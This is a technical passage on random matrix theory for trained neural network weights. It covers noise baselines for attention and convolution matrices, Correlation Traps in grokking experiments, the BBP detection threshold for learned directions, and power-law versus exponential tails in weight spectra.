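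The bulk can also widen during training. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024), Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues trained a transformer with about 210,000 parameters and fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law to its 64 by 16 key matrices. In the first layer, the fitted noise variance rose from 0.34 at the start to 0.76 after 5,000 steps, while the share of the spectrum that followed the law fell from 99% to 80%. Across the layers, 15–25% of the spectrum ended up in the tail. They suggest that training may have further randomized the lower part of the spectrum.

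The noise scale in that first layer grew by about 50%. In units of the initial noise scale, the upper edge of the bulk moved from 1.5 to about 2.2, so using a fresh draw from the initial distribution as the baseline would mean counting part of the new bulk as outliers. However, the matrices are very small, and the fit had two free parameters.

Some of the bulk of a long-trained matrix may be noise from the random choice of training examples. The entries of that noise need not be independent. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of an input vector and an error vector, so correlations among the inputs carry over into the updates. Accumulated noise can therefore depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law even when the matrix contains no learned feature. The updates also contain responses to the training data, and many weak responses together may look random. A good fit to the law can't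 distinguish between these possibilities or show that the bulk is left over from initialization.

Weight decay also affects the difference between final and initial weights. If a fraction $s$ of the initial weights remains, the final matrix is $sW_0$ plus the accumulated updates. Subtracting all of $W_0$ therefore leaves the updates plus $-(1-s)W_0$. With $s = 0.21$, the difference contains the initial noise at 79% strength with its sign reversed. Subtracting $sW_0$ instead isolates the updates. When $s$ is close to zero and the initial and final matrices have the same noise scale, the noise scale of the plain difference is about 41% higher, so weak learned directions are harder to see in it than in the final matrix.

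### Products, convolutions and shared heads

In one attention head, the attention score between vectors $x$ and $y$ is proportional to $x^T W_Q^T W_K\, y$. The score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product $M = W_Q^T W_K$, so it's natural to study the singular values of $M$. The Marchenko–Pastur law is the wrong null model for $M$, even when both factors are pure noise, because all the entries in one row of $M$ use the same column of $W_Q$ and so are not independent. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, make the same point about the attention scores of an untrained transformer.

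The singular values of the product of two independent square noise matrices extend to $\sqrt{27/4} \approx 2.60$, in units of the product of the two noise scales. Those of a single Gaussian matrix with the same entry variance extend only to 2. Using 2 as the threshold for the product would misclassify about 6% of its singular values as outliers, even though it is pure noise.

The error is worse for a real attention head. In LLaMA-3-8B, each head has 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, so $M$ is 4,096 by 4,096 but has at most 128 nonzero singular values. If both factors are noise, these lie between about 0.76 and 1.26 in units of the product of the two noise scales. Treating $M$ as a square matrix of independent entries would mean dividing by a noise scale 5.7 times smaller, so the same singular values would run from 4.3 to 7.1 and all 128 would count as outliers.

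The simplest remedy is to simulate the baseline by multiplying two random Gaussian matrices with the same shapes and variances as the trained factors. The same method works for the product of the value and attention-output matrices. Llama and Pythia also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so $M$ describes only the match between a query and a key at the same position. The null law is the same at other distances because a rotated Gaussian matrix is still Gaussian.

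Hayase and colleagues also studied the attention matrix, which contains the weights each position gives to the others. They proved that the bulk of its spectrum departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law at random initialization, contrary to earlier work that had assumed independent entries. As the text gets longer, the matrix's largest singular value tends to 1 and almost all the others shrink. This outlier is another case of the centring trap, because attention weights are positive and each row sums to one, which gives the matrix a nonzero mean even before training.

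The weights of a convolutional layer can be arranged into matrices in more than one way. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and a 3 by 3 window has nine weights for each pair of channels. One can flatten it into a 4,608 by 512 matrix, with $q = 1/9$ and noise singular values between 0.67 and 1.33, or cut it into nine square matrices, each with $q = 1$ and noise singular values between 0 and 2. The flattened matrix is better for finding a pattern that repeats across the window, and the slices are better for finding one confined to a single position. Outlier counts from the two methods are not comparable.

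Shared key-value heads have a similar effect. In LLaMA-3-8B, the key matrix has $q = 1/4$, while the query matrix has $q = 1$. Splitting both into heads makes every piece 128 by 4,096, with $q = 1/32$ and noise singular values between 0.82 and 1.18. Four query heads share each key head, so an outlier in one key head can affect four query–key products. These effects shouldn't be counted as independent findings.

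Some software copies each shared key head four times to match the number of query heads. Analysing the expanded matrix is a mistake because copying doubles the nonzero singular values, while the matrix's new square shape puts the apparent edge at 2. A matrix of pure noise would then have singular values up to 3, and roughly 450 of its 1,024 nonzero singular values would lie beyond that edge.

### Outliers that survive shuffling

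Prakash and Martin found that a trained matrix sometimes deviates from the Marchenko–Pastur law even after its entries are shuffled, which should destroy any learned arrangement. They call an outlier in the shuffled matrix's spectrum a Correlation Trap and propose it as a sign of overfitting that requires no training or test data.

They looked for these outliers in networks that show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. When they continued training for much longer, accuracy on new data fell again while training accuracy stayed high, a phase they call anti-grokking. Its accuracies resemble those before grokking, so it's a useful test of whether the weights can be used to distinguish the two phases.

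The experiments covered three settings:

- A classifier with three weight layers, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to 10 million steps.
- A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number.
- An eight-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, trained for 1.5 million steps to combine pairs of facts from a synthetic database.

In the first layer of the digit classifier, trained without weight decay, the shuffled matrix had no traps before grokking or at peak test accuracy, but 9 after the collapse. As the previous section described, the same layer's shuffled spectrum matched the Marchenko–Pastur law early in training but not at the end.

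In the addition transformer, none of the eight matrices had a trap in the first two phases. Each had between 3 and 7 in the last phase, when average test accuracy had fallen from 97% to 68%. In the GPT-2-style model, traps appeared around the time test loss began to rise from its minimum.

A network can have a few traps and still perform well on new data. In a robustness check on the digit classifier, with five checkpoints per phase, Prakash and Martin counted an average of 2.3 traps across the three layers during the grokking phase and 34 during anti-grokking. Weight decay of 0.01 reduced the average number of traps in the first layer at the end of training from 7.5 to 2, and accuracy also fell less.

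A shuffle keeps the values of the entries and randomizes their positions, so a trap has to come from the values. One possible cause is a nonzero mean, and the earlier paper *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* described traps as a large shift in the mean. A few extreme entries can also cause a trap. In a 784 by 200 matrix, the shape of the classifier's first layer, a single entry about 20 standard deviations from zero is enough to produce an outlier.

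Prakash and Martin tested both explanations on one checkpoint after the collapse, repeating each shuffle 50 times:

| Change before shuffling | Total traps in the three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 |
| Adjust the largest entries, one per trap, by the same total amount as a trap removal | 37.6 |
| Set those entries to zero | 22.8 |

Subtracting the mean makes little difference, so a nonzero mean can't explain most of the traps. Zeroing a few dozen entries out of nearly 200,000 removed 40% of them. Prakash and Martin conclude that traps are more complex than a few large weights, but the remaining traps could come from the next-largest entries. A better control would limit every entry to a few standard deviations before shuffling. Traps seem to come mainly from heavy-tailed entries, whatever they indicate about overfitting.

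A trap, meaning an outlying direction in the shuffled matrix, can still be a useful symptom. To test whether traps affect the model, Prakash and Martin removed this direction, put the entries back in their original positions, and continued training. They repeated the removal during a further 3,000 passes through the data. Test accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.5%, compared with 58.9% when they edited the largest weights instead and 50.8% when they did neither. This suggests that trap directions capture something beyond the few largest weights, though accuracy was still well below the 89% average that similar networks reached during grokking in another of the paper's experiments.

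Removing a trap can raise test error, lower it or leave it unchanged, so Prakash and Martin rank traps by how much removing each one changes the model's outputs on random inputs. In the three settings, the rank correlation between this score and the change in test error was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.71. The score can help decide which traps to examine first, but finding out whether a trap is harmful still requires labelled data.

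For large models, the only evidence is trap counts. Prakash and Martin found many traps in some layers of OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They didn't remove these traps or measure their effect on outputs, and they had no earlier checkpoints to show when the traps appeared. Large language models can have extreme weights for reasons unrelated to overfitting, so the counts alone don't show that either model is overfitted.

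## How strong a learned direction must be to show

Even with the right null model and an accurate noise scale, the spectrum shows only part of what a network has learned. A learned direction affects the largest singular values only if it is strong enough relative to the noise. The change at the critical strength is called the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. A direction below that strength produces no outlier, and no singular vector points noticeably towards it.

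### The threshold and the outlier

Take a single learned direction added to noise:

$$W = \theta\, u v^T + N$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors, $N$ is noise with independent entries of equal variance, and $\theta$ is the strength of the spike in units of the noise scale. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) worked out what happens as such a matrix grows at a fixed aspect ratio, assuming that $u$ and $v$ are independent of the noise.

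If $\theta$ is at most $q^{1/4}$, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise, $1+\sqrt{q}$. If $\theta$ is larger, there is an outlier at

$$s = \sqrt{\theta^2 + 1 + q + \frac{q}{\theta^2}}$$

Its singular vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$ have these squared overlaps with the true directions:

$$(u\cdot\tilde u)^2 = \frac{\theta^4 - q}{\theta^4 + \theta^2}, \qquad (v\cdot\tilde v)^2 = \frac{\theta^4 - q}{\theta^4 + q\,\theta^2}$$

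A squared overlap of 1 means the two vectors lie along the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For a square matrix, the threshold is 1, the outlier is at $\theta + 1/\theta$, and both squared overlaps equal $1 - 1/\theta^2$. The table compares a square matrix with one shaped like the key matrix of LLaMA-3-8B ($q = 1/4$, threshold 0.71).

| $\theta$ | Square: outlier | Square: squared overlap, both vectors | Key matrix: outlier | Key matrix: squared overlap, $v$ | Key matrix: squared overlap, $u$ |
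|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 0 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 3.21 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

In a rectangular matrix, the noise distorts the longer vector, $u$, more than the shorter one. For the key matrix, the longer vector is the direction in the residual stream, which is usually the one a researcher wants to interpret.

In raw units, the threshold is $\sigma (nm)^{1/4}$. If a spike at this threshold is spread evenly over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each entry is 1/64 of the standard deviation of the noise. The spectrum can therefore reveal patterns that are too faint to see in individual entries.

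The threshold also depends on whether one analyzes the full matrix or each head separately. Each of the eight heads in LLaMA-3-8B's key matrix has $q = 1/32$, which lowers the threshold from 0.71 for the full matrix to 0.42. A direction confined to one head is therefore easier to find in that head than in the full matrix. But a direction spread evenly over all eight heads is easier to find in the full matrix, because each head has only $1/\sqrt{8}$ of its strength, and it would need a total strength of 1.19 to show up in any single head.

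Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved the original result for covariance matrices of complex Gaussian data. They also found that an outlier varies more than the edge does, because its fluctuations shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while those of the edge shrink as $n^{-2/3}$. For a square matrix with $n = 4{,}096$ and $\theta = 1.2$, the outlier's standard deviation is about 0.01, so the outlier at 2.03 usually clears the 95% threshold of 2.002. For $n = 512$, the standard deviation is about 0.025, roughly the distance between the outlier and the threshold of 2.010, so a test would miss this spike fairly often. In a finite matrix the transition is gradual, over a range of $\theta$ of order $n^{-1/3}$.

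### Why weak spikes disappear

Baik and colleagues wrote that they did not yet have an intuitive explanation for the critical value. The later proof by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi makes it easier to understand.

Suppose $W$ has an outlier $s$ with singular vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$, so that $W\tilde v = s\tilde u$ and $W^T\tilde u = s\tilde v$. Solve these equations for $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$, then take the dot products with $u$ and $v$. Terms such as $u^T N v$ vanish in a large matrix because the spike is independent of the noise. For a square matrix, what remains is

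$$\text{average over noise singular values } t \text{ of } \frac{s}{s^2 - t^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{\theta}$$

The average on the left is small when $s$ is far above the noise, and it grows as $s$ falls towards the edge. A weaker spike makes the right side larger, so its outlier has to be closer to the edge. The average reaches its maximum of 1 at the edge, where $s = 2$, so for $\theta$ below 1 the equation has no solution and there is no outlier.

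The average stays finite because very few noise singular values lie close to the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that, when the density follows a power law near the edge, a threshold exists if and only if the density falls to zero at the edge. Random orthogonal noise has no threshold. All its singular values equal 1, so the average grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1, and every spike, however weak, produces an outlier. For example, a spike of strength 0.1 would produce an outlier at 1.05.

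A square $W$ stretches the true input direction $v$ to a length of about $\sqrt{\theta^2 + 1}$, because the noise adds a perpendicular component of length 1. For $\theta = 1.2$ that length is 1.56, well below the 2 that noise reaches on its own. The outlier reaches 2.03 only because its input vector combines $v$ with noise directions that increase the output length. For $\theta = 0.9$, no such combination gives a length above 2.

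Other sources of noise can add thresholds. In *How Does Attention Help?*, Seddik (2026) found two successive transitions in a model of pooled token embeddings, one due to the finite vocabulary and the other to the finite number of sequences.

### What an outlier's vector contains

At $\theta = 1.2$ in a square matrix, the outlier's vector makes an angle of 56 degrees with the learned direction, and 69% of its squared length is noise. Anyone who interprets the vector by its largest components will mostly be describing noise. At $\theta = 3$, the angle is 19 degrees and 11% of the squared length is noise.

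The rest of the learned direction is spread thinly over the singular vectors of the bulk, so removing the outlier doesn't remove all of it. Before the removal, the matrix maps $v$ onto $u$ with strength $\theta$. Afterwards, the strength is

$$\theta - \Big(\theta + \frac{1}{\theta}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\theta^2}\Big) = \frac{1}{\theta^3}$$

For $\theta = 1.2$ this is 0.58, nearly half of the original 1.2. For $\theta = 3$, only about 1% of the original is left. So if an ablation deletes an outlier close to the edge and finds little effect, that is weak evidence that the learned direction is unimportant, because much of the direction is still in the matrix.

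The outlier formula can be inverted to estimate the true strength from the observed singular value:

$$\theta^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[s^2 - 1 - q + \sqrt{(s^2 - 1 - q)^2 - 4q}\,\Big]$$

The formula printed in Staats and colleagues' 2022 paper lacks the factor of one half. In a square matrix, an outlier at 2.5 comes from a spike of strength 2. Any outlier between 2 and 2.5 therefore comes from a learned direction weaker than the strongest direction in the noise. Staats and colleagues saw this in the first hidden layer of an image classifier trained with 40% of its labels shuffled, where several corrected outliers fell well inside the range of the noise. Shrinkage starts from the same correction and reduces observed singular values to undo the inflation.

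Nishikawa and colleagues checked the overlap formula on synthetic matrices with $q = 1/2$ and spikes of strength 3 and 2. The squared overlaps averaged 0.94 and 0.86, within about 0.001 of the theory even for 100 by 200 matrices. They then estimated overlaps for the outliers in small image networks, and the layer averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. Those averages give most weight to the outliers farthest from the edge, so many individual vectors are probably less accurate than the averages suggest. The true directions in a trained network are unknown, so the estimates depend on the signal-plus-noise model being accurate.

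If two spikes have the same strength, their outliers coincide and each singular vector can be any mixture of the two directions. In practice this happens whenever the strengths differ by less than the random scatter. The two vectors together still identify a plane, but neither is meaningful on its own. Even without noise, the signal's singular vectors may not be the network's features, which may overlap in superposition.

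### When other tests succeed where the spectrum fails

A spike below the threshold may still be detectable by a test that uses more than the singular values. In *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) studied whether this is possible for symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise, where the threshold is also 1. They call a test successful if its rates of false alarms and missed spikes both tend to zero as the matrix grows.

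The main tool here is contiguity. The spiked matrices are contiguous to the pure noise ones if every outcome that becomes vanishingly rare under pure noise as the matrices grow also does so with the spike. No test can then reliably tell the two apart, because it would need an outcome that almost never happens under pure noise and almost always happens with the spike.

To prove contiguity, they show that the average squared likelihood ratio between the two cases stays bounded. If the spike is $\theta x x^T$, this average is

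$$\mathbb{E}\,\exp\Big(\frac{n\theta^2}{2}(x\cdot x')^2\Big)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two independent draws of the possible spike direction. For directions drawn uniformly at random, $\sqrt{n}\,(x \cdot x')$ behaves like a standard normal variable, and the average tends to $1/\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. This is finite for every $\theta$ below 1. So if a spike could point anywhere, and all we have is the matrix, no test succeeds below the threshold.

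Tests that use only the eigenvalues fail below the threshold for every kind of spike. Gaussian noise looks the same after a rotation, so the eigenvalues don't depend on the spike's direction. But the spike may have structure that the eigenvalues don't reflect, such as sparsity. Sparse directions share their nonzero positions often enough to make large overlaps more common, and the bound above can then fail. According to Perry and colleagues, if fewer than about 5% of a spike's components are nonzero, an exhaustive search can detect it at some strengths below the threshold. Such a search is too slow for large matrices, and physicists have conjectured that no fast algorithm can detect the spike at those strengths.

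Much sparser spikes are easy to find by listing the largest weights. Consider a spike of strength 0.9 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, confined to ten rows and ten columns. It produces no outlier in the spectrum, but each of its 100 entries is 0.09 in units of the noise scale, or 5.8 standard deviations of the noise in a single weight. With noise added, about half of these entries will be more than 5.8 standard deviations from zero. Pure noise would produce fewer than one such entry, on average, among all 16.8 million.

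When the noise is non-Gaussian, applying a suitable function to every entry of the matrix before computing the eigenvalues also lowers the threshold, as Perry and colleagues prove under mild conditions. Choosing the function requires knowing the noise distribution, which is realistic soon after initialization but less so after long training.

Even when success in their sense is impossible, some evidence of a spike remains. El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, calculated the smallest possible sum of the two error rates for spikes whose components all have the same size and random signs. For a square matrix and $\theta = 0.9$, it is 0.71, while guessing gives 1. The best test would give about 36% false alarms and miss about 36% of the spikes. That is too unreliable to be useful for a single matrix, but one could combine the evidence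 from many layers. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018) shows more generally that, for structured spikes, the strength at which the best test starts to succeed need not be the strength at which the signal appears in the spectrum.

Information from outside the matrix, such as the saved initial weights, can help much more. Suppose that 72% of a square matrix's variance comes from its initial weights, as the previous section calculated for Pythia-1.4B with the lower weight decay. Subtracting what remains of them reduces the noise scale to 53% of its former value. A spike of strength 0.9 then has a strength of 1.7 relative to the remaining noise, which gives an outlier at 2.29 with a squared overlap of 0.65. This assumes that the accumulated updates, apart from the spike, behave like equal-variance noise.

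A researcher might also get a candidate for $v$ from activations, the vectors that pass through the network when it runs, by taking the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, and then compute the squared length of $Wv$. Under pure noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the squared length is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.022. If the candidate is exactly right, a spike of strength 0.9 raises it to 1.81, more than 35 standard deviations higher.

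If the researcher also has a candidate for $u$, they can compute $u^T W v$, whose standard deviation under noise is only 1/64. Even after a million pairs of candidates, the largest value from noise would be around 5 standard deviations, or 0.08, so this test can detect much weaker spikes than the spectrum can. The spectrum has a higher threshold because the largest singular value is the maximum of $u^T W v$ over all pairs of unit vectors, and noise alone makes this product large for some pairs. The advantage disappears if the researcher chooses the candidates by looking for directions that $W$ amplifies.

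### How training creates spikes

A single step of gradient descent can create a spike. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the first step in a network with one hidden layer, trained on Gaussian inputs with labels from a teacher function. The update to a hidden unit's weights is an average of the inputs, each multiplied by the error on that example, the unit's output weight, and the slope of the nonlinear function.

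At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so the errors are close to the labels. The activation function's slope varies between units and examples, but its average is the same for all units. The weights of every hidden unit therefore move along nearly the same direction, the label-weighted average of the inputs, by an amount proportional to the unit's output weight. Since the columns of the update are all nearly multiples of one vector, the update is approximately a single rank-one spike.

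Ba and colleagues prove that the resulting singular vector aligns with the linear part of the teacher function. With the smaller of the two learning rates they consider, the spike is about as strong as the initial noise, and the new features improve on random ones but can't beat the best linear model. With the larger rate, which grows as the square root of the network's width, the network can do better than any linear model for some teacher functions.

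When there are about as many examples as input dimensions, a label-weighted average of the inputs has a substantial length even if the labels are random. Random labels therefore also produce a rank-one update of comparable size, in a direction that reflects accidents of the sample, so the spike doesn't prove that the network has found the teacher's rule.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) relates the BBP transition to training settings. The spike's strength depends on the step size and the size of the average gradient, while the variance of the initial weights sets the noise level. For the same update, halving the initial weights doubles $\theta$ and can make a hidden direction visible.

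An outlier can also disappear as training continues. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) describes a solvable model in which an outlier may never appear, appear and stay, or appear only for a limited time. The model's inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The network learns quickly along the directions with large variation, which reveals the teacher early. Along the others it keeps fitting noise, which can eventually grow enough to hide the outlier. The overlap with the teacher peaks while the outlier is visible. If real networks behave this way, a learned direction may have been visible earlier in training even when the final checkpoint has no outliers, so earlier checkpoints are worth checking. The model leaves out the interactions between layers and the heavy-tailed spectra of many deep networks.

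Learned spikes also violate the formulas' assumption that a spike's directions are independent of the noise. Training computes each update by passing data forwards and errors backwards through the current weights, so the spike's directions depend on the initial noise. Terms such as $u^T N v$, which vanished in the derivation above, may therefore not vanish here. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) develops a theory that tracks this dependence over many gradient steps. The theory predicts when the first outlier leaves the bulk, which the paper calls the BBP time, and where the outliers go afterwards. Its predictions matched simulations of a network with three hidden layers trained on a simple target function.

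Lauditi and colleagues also trained convolutional networks of different widths to sort small photographs into ten classes. The bulk kept its initial shape while outliers moved out of it, and networks of width 256 behaved much like those of width 2,048. A fixed bulk with a few spikes describes these networks well, although the standard formulas for the spikes' strengths and overlaps are only approximate.

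### When there are many learned directions

But Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshaped the entire bulk when tasks had many possible outputs, such as classifying ImageNet images or predicting text as GPT models do. They reproduced this in a simple linear network by letting the number of outputs grow with the width.

The formulas for outliers and overlaps assume that the number of spikes stays fixed as the matrix grows. In that case, only the noise affects each spike. If the number of spikes is a sizeable fraction of the matrix's dimension, the spikes also affect one another and change the bulk.

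Free probability, the theory of sums of large independent random matrices, gives the correction. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the directions in a square matrix have strength $\theta$ and the rest have none. The edges of the spectrum are the values of

$$s = w + \frac{1-p}{w} + \frac{p\,w}{w^2 - \theta^2}$$

at the points where its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. With $p = 0$ this reduces to $w + 1/w$, whose minimum for positive $w$ is the familiar edge at 2.

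When a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 400 directions of strength 3, the outliers spread over a band from 2.89 to 3.73, whereas the single-spike formula puts them all at 3.33. The edge of the noise also drops from 2 to 1.89. A researcher who inverted the single-spike formula for each outlier would conclude that the strengths range from about 2.5 to 3.4, even though they are all 3.

Weak learned directions can become visible as a group. One spike of strength 0.9 produces no outlier, but 100 such spikes move the upper edge of the singular values from 2 to 2.05. About 15 singular values then exceed the 95% threshold for pure noise. That count has no simple relation to the number of learned directions, and none of the 15 singular vectors corresponds to a single learned direction.

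In *Singular vectors of sums of rectangular random matrices*, Landau, Mel and Ganguli (2023) study signals of this kind, which they call the "extensive spike model". Their setting is closer to the attention-output matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where Dewage and colleagues counted more than a third of the singular values as outliers. For such matrices, we can't use the single-spike formulas to calculate how accurately each singular vector matches a learned direction.

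## When the spectrum has a long tail and no clear edge

In many trained matrices, the singular values thin out gradually beyond the bulk, leaving no gap in which to place a threshold. Noise may still fill the lower part of the spectrum, with learned directions of varying strength above it. Training may instead have reshaped the whole matrix, so that the Marchenko–Pastur edge no longer separates noise from learned structure.

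The first reading needs no special mechanism. In a square matrix, a spike of strength $\theta$ produces an outlier at $\theta + 1/\theta$, so weak spikes crowd together near the edge. Spikes with strengths between 1 and 1.5 all produce outliers between 2 and 2.17. A few dozen learned directions of evenly graded strength can therefore hide the gap.

### Martin and Mahoney's phases

Martin and Mahoney hold the second view for large modern networks. They sort spectra into "5+1" phases of training:

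- Random-like: the spectrum matches pure noise.
- Bleeding-out: a few singular values lie just beyond the edge.
- Bulk+spikes: the outliers are clearly separate from the bulk.
- Bulk-decay: the top of the bulk stretches into a tail, and the edge disappears.
- Heavy-tailed: the tail follows a power law, possibly cut off at large values.
- Rank-collapse (the "+1"): one or a few huge singular values dominate, and most of the rest are close to zero.

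They moved a small image classifier from the random-like phase to the heavy-tailed one by lowering only the batch size, from 500 to 2, and accuracy on new images rose along the way. Extreme regularization produced rank-collapse. They attribute the tail to correlations that training builds up at every scale. They still write the weight matrix as noise plus signal, but the noise part shrinks as the signal grows, and they model the signal as a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries.

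In a power-law spectrum, the density of squared singular values $x = s^2$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. WeightWatcher fits $\alpha$ to each layer, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual interpretation: 2 to 4 is well regularized, below 2 suggests overfitting, and above 4 suggests an under-trained, nearly random layer. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) uses a looser cutoff, counting any layer below 6 as being in the power-law regime. The diagnosis failed in one case it reports, where replacing a language model's normalization layers with a bounded function raised the share of layers in that regime from 63.6% to 92.2% but made validation loss 27.9% worse.

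### The Hill estimator

The usual evidence for a power law is a straight line on a log-log plot of how many squared singular values exceed $x$. This evidence is weak because the tails are short. In a square matrix, a tail that runs from the edge at singular value 2 to singular value 6.3 covers a factor of ten in $x$. Over that range, a straight line explains 92% of the variance even when the true tail is exponential. The right end of the line is also based on few points. If the count falls as $x^{-2}$, only 10 of 100 tail values lie in the right half of the plot.

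The Hill estimator measures the slope more directly. Sort the squared singular values from largest to smallest and compute

$$\hat a_k = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_{k+1}}\right]^{-1}$$

If the number of values above $x$ falls as $x^{-a}$, the average logarithm in the brackets is $1/a$ for every $k$, so a plot of $\hat a_k$ against $k$ is flat. The exponent of the density is then $\alpha = a + 1$. For other tails, the plot drifts. If each value is 3% smaller than the one before, for example, the estimate falls from about 3.1 at $k = 20$ to about 0.65 at $k = 100$, and no single exponent describes the tail.

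Thamm and colleagues used a local version that averages the slopes over a moving window of 20 values. They found no plateau in one layer from each of four networks (two fully connected networks, a small convolutional network and AlexNet). In the output layer of VGG19, another image classifier, the estimate was about 1 for intermediate values and rose to about 2 for the largest. A window of 20 gives a scatter of around 22% for independent data, so the doubling is hard to attribute to chance.

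They also ran significance tests on eight layers from four image networks. For each layer, they fitted a power law, generated 2,500 synthetic data sets from the fit, and checked how often these deviated from a power law as much as the real data did. They then compared the power law with one that has an exponential cutoff. The tests rejected the pure power law in six of the eight layers. In one of those six, the pure power law narrowly passed the first test (p = 0.059), but the version with a cutoff fitted significantly better.

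The synthetic data sets consist of independent draws, but singular values are not independent. As with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test discussed earlier, this mismatch probably makes the test too lenient, so the six rejections are more convincing than the two acceptances.

All eight fitted exponents were between 2.07 and 3.02, which counts as well regularized on WeightWatcher's usual scale. A fitted $\alpha$ in the recommended range is therefore not evidence that the tail follows a power law. Thamm and colleagues describe the exponent as a heuristic for describing spectra rather than a genuine property of the tail.

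The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Martin and Mahoney allow for a cutoff, and Thamm and colleagues agree that the tails are heavy. A tail that doesn't follow a power law can also hide the edge just as well as one that does. Thamm and colleagues base their case for a random bulk mainly on separate tests of the singular vectors and of the spacing between singular values.

### Heavy tails without heavy-tailed entries

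*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) points out that the individual weights of trained networks aren't heavy-tailed, although their spectra are. So a few enormous weights can't explain the tails. A spectrum can have a long tail without them because a strong direction spread over the whole matrix adds very little to each entry.

They also reject the idea that the tail is simply inherited from the data, because different architectures trained on the same data don't have similar exponents.

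Their alternative, the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur law, weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues. For $N$ eigenvalues, the joint probability density is proportional to

$$\prod_i e^{-V(x_i)} \prod_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|^{\kappa/N}$$

The first product keeps the eigenvalues from spreading too far, and the second pushes them apart. In an ordinary real random matrix, the exponent in the second product is 1, so $\kappa = N$. The total repulsion on each eigenvalue then grows with $N$, which holds the eigenvalues in a rigid arrangement with a sharp edge. If $\kappa$ stays fixed as the matrix grows, the total repulsion stays finite. Random scatter then matters as much as repulsion, and some eigenvalues lie far out. At $\kappa = 0$, the eigenvalues are independent draws.

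Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that structure in a matrix lowers $\kappa$ because it restricts the directions its eigenvectors can take. For example, a matrix that compares 1,000 training examples for a network with ten outputs is a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of blocks, each 10 by 10. With no structure, $\kappa$ is 10,000. If the eigenvectors factor into a part for examples and a part for outputs, $\kappa$ is about 100. If only the diagonal blocks are nonzero, $\kappa$ is about 9.

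Extending the theory from these matrices to weights requires further assumptions. The theory treats training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the initial distribution. It also treats the weights as the solution to a regression on the network's learned features, which describes a final layer better than a middle layer.

For weight matrices, the density at large $x$ is proportional to

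$$x^{\frac{\kappa}{2q}+\frac{\kappa}{2}-1}\,e^{-\beta x}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Hodgkinson and colleagues call this a truncated power law, but the power of $x$ is negative only if $\kappa$ is below $2q/(1+q)$, which is 1 for a square matrix. Their own fits to a small image classifier trained with different batch sizes used $\kappa$ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 at $q \approx 0.33$, where the limit is 0.49. Only the last of these has a tail that starts out as a falling power law. The other two have no edge, but their tails are essentially exponential. As $\kappa$ grows, the law approaches the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law, and separate spikes have to be added through a covariance matrix.

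Taken literally, the weak repulsion also implies that neighbouring eigenvalues are almost independent, but Thamm and colleagues found the ordinary strong repulsion in trained image networks. The new law may therefore fit the shape of a histogram well without describing the process that produced it.

### What Wilson and colleagues derive and fit

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, ask whether the spectrum can measure how good a network is. They derive a score, the Bayes free energy, from the probability of the training labels given the learned features. For a final layer with squared singular values $x_i$ it is

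$$F = \frac{r}{2}\,\overline{x} - \frac{1}{2}\,\overline{\ln x} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\pi}{r}$$

where the bars are averages over the spectrum and $r$ is a regularization strength. Lower is better. The derivation assumes a regression problem and a network that fits its training data perfectly.

If $r$ takes its best value, $1/\overline{x}$, the score is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the $x_i$ to their geometric mean. For the two-by-two matrix at the start, with squared singular values 100 and 25, the means are 62.5 and 50, and the logarithmic term is 0.11. This term would be zero if the singular values were equal, so the score penalizes an uneven spectrum, which is surprising because the theory is meant to explain why heavy tails are good.

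When Wilson and colleagues insert the High-Temperature law, the free energy is lowest in the Marchenko–Pastur limit. They argue that a random matrix can't fit a complex training set, so the score favours the spectrum closest to Marchenko–Pastur among networks that do fit. On this account, heavy tails worsen the score but are needed to fit the data.

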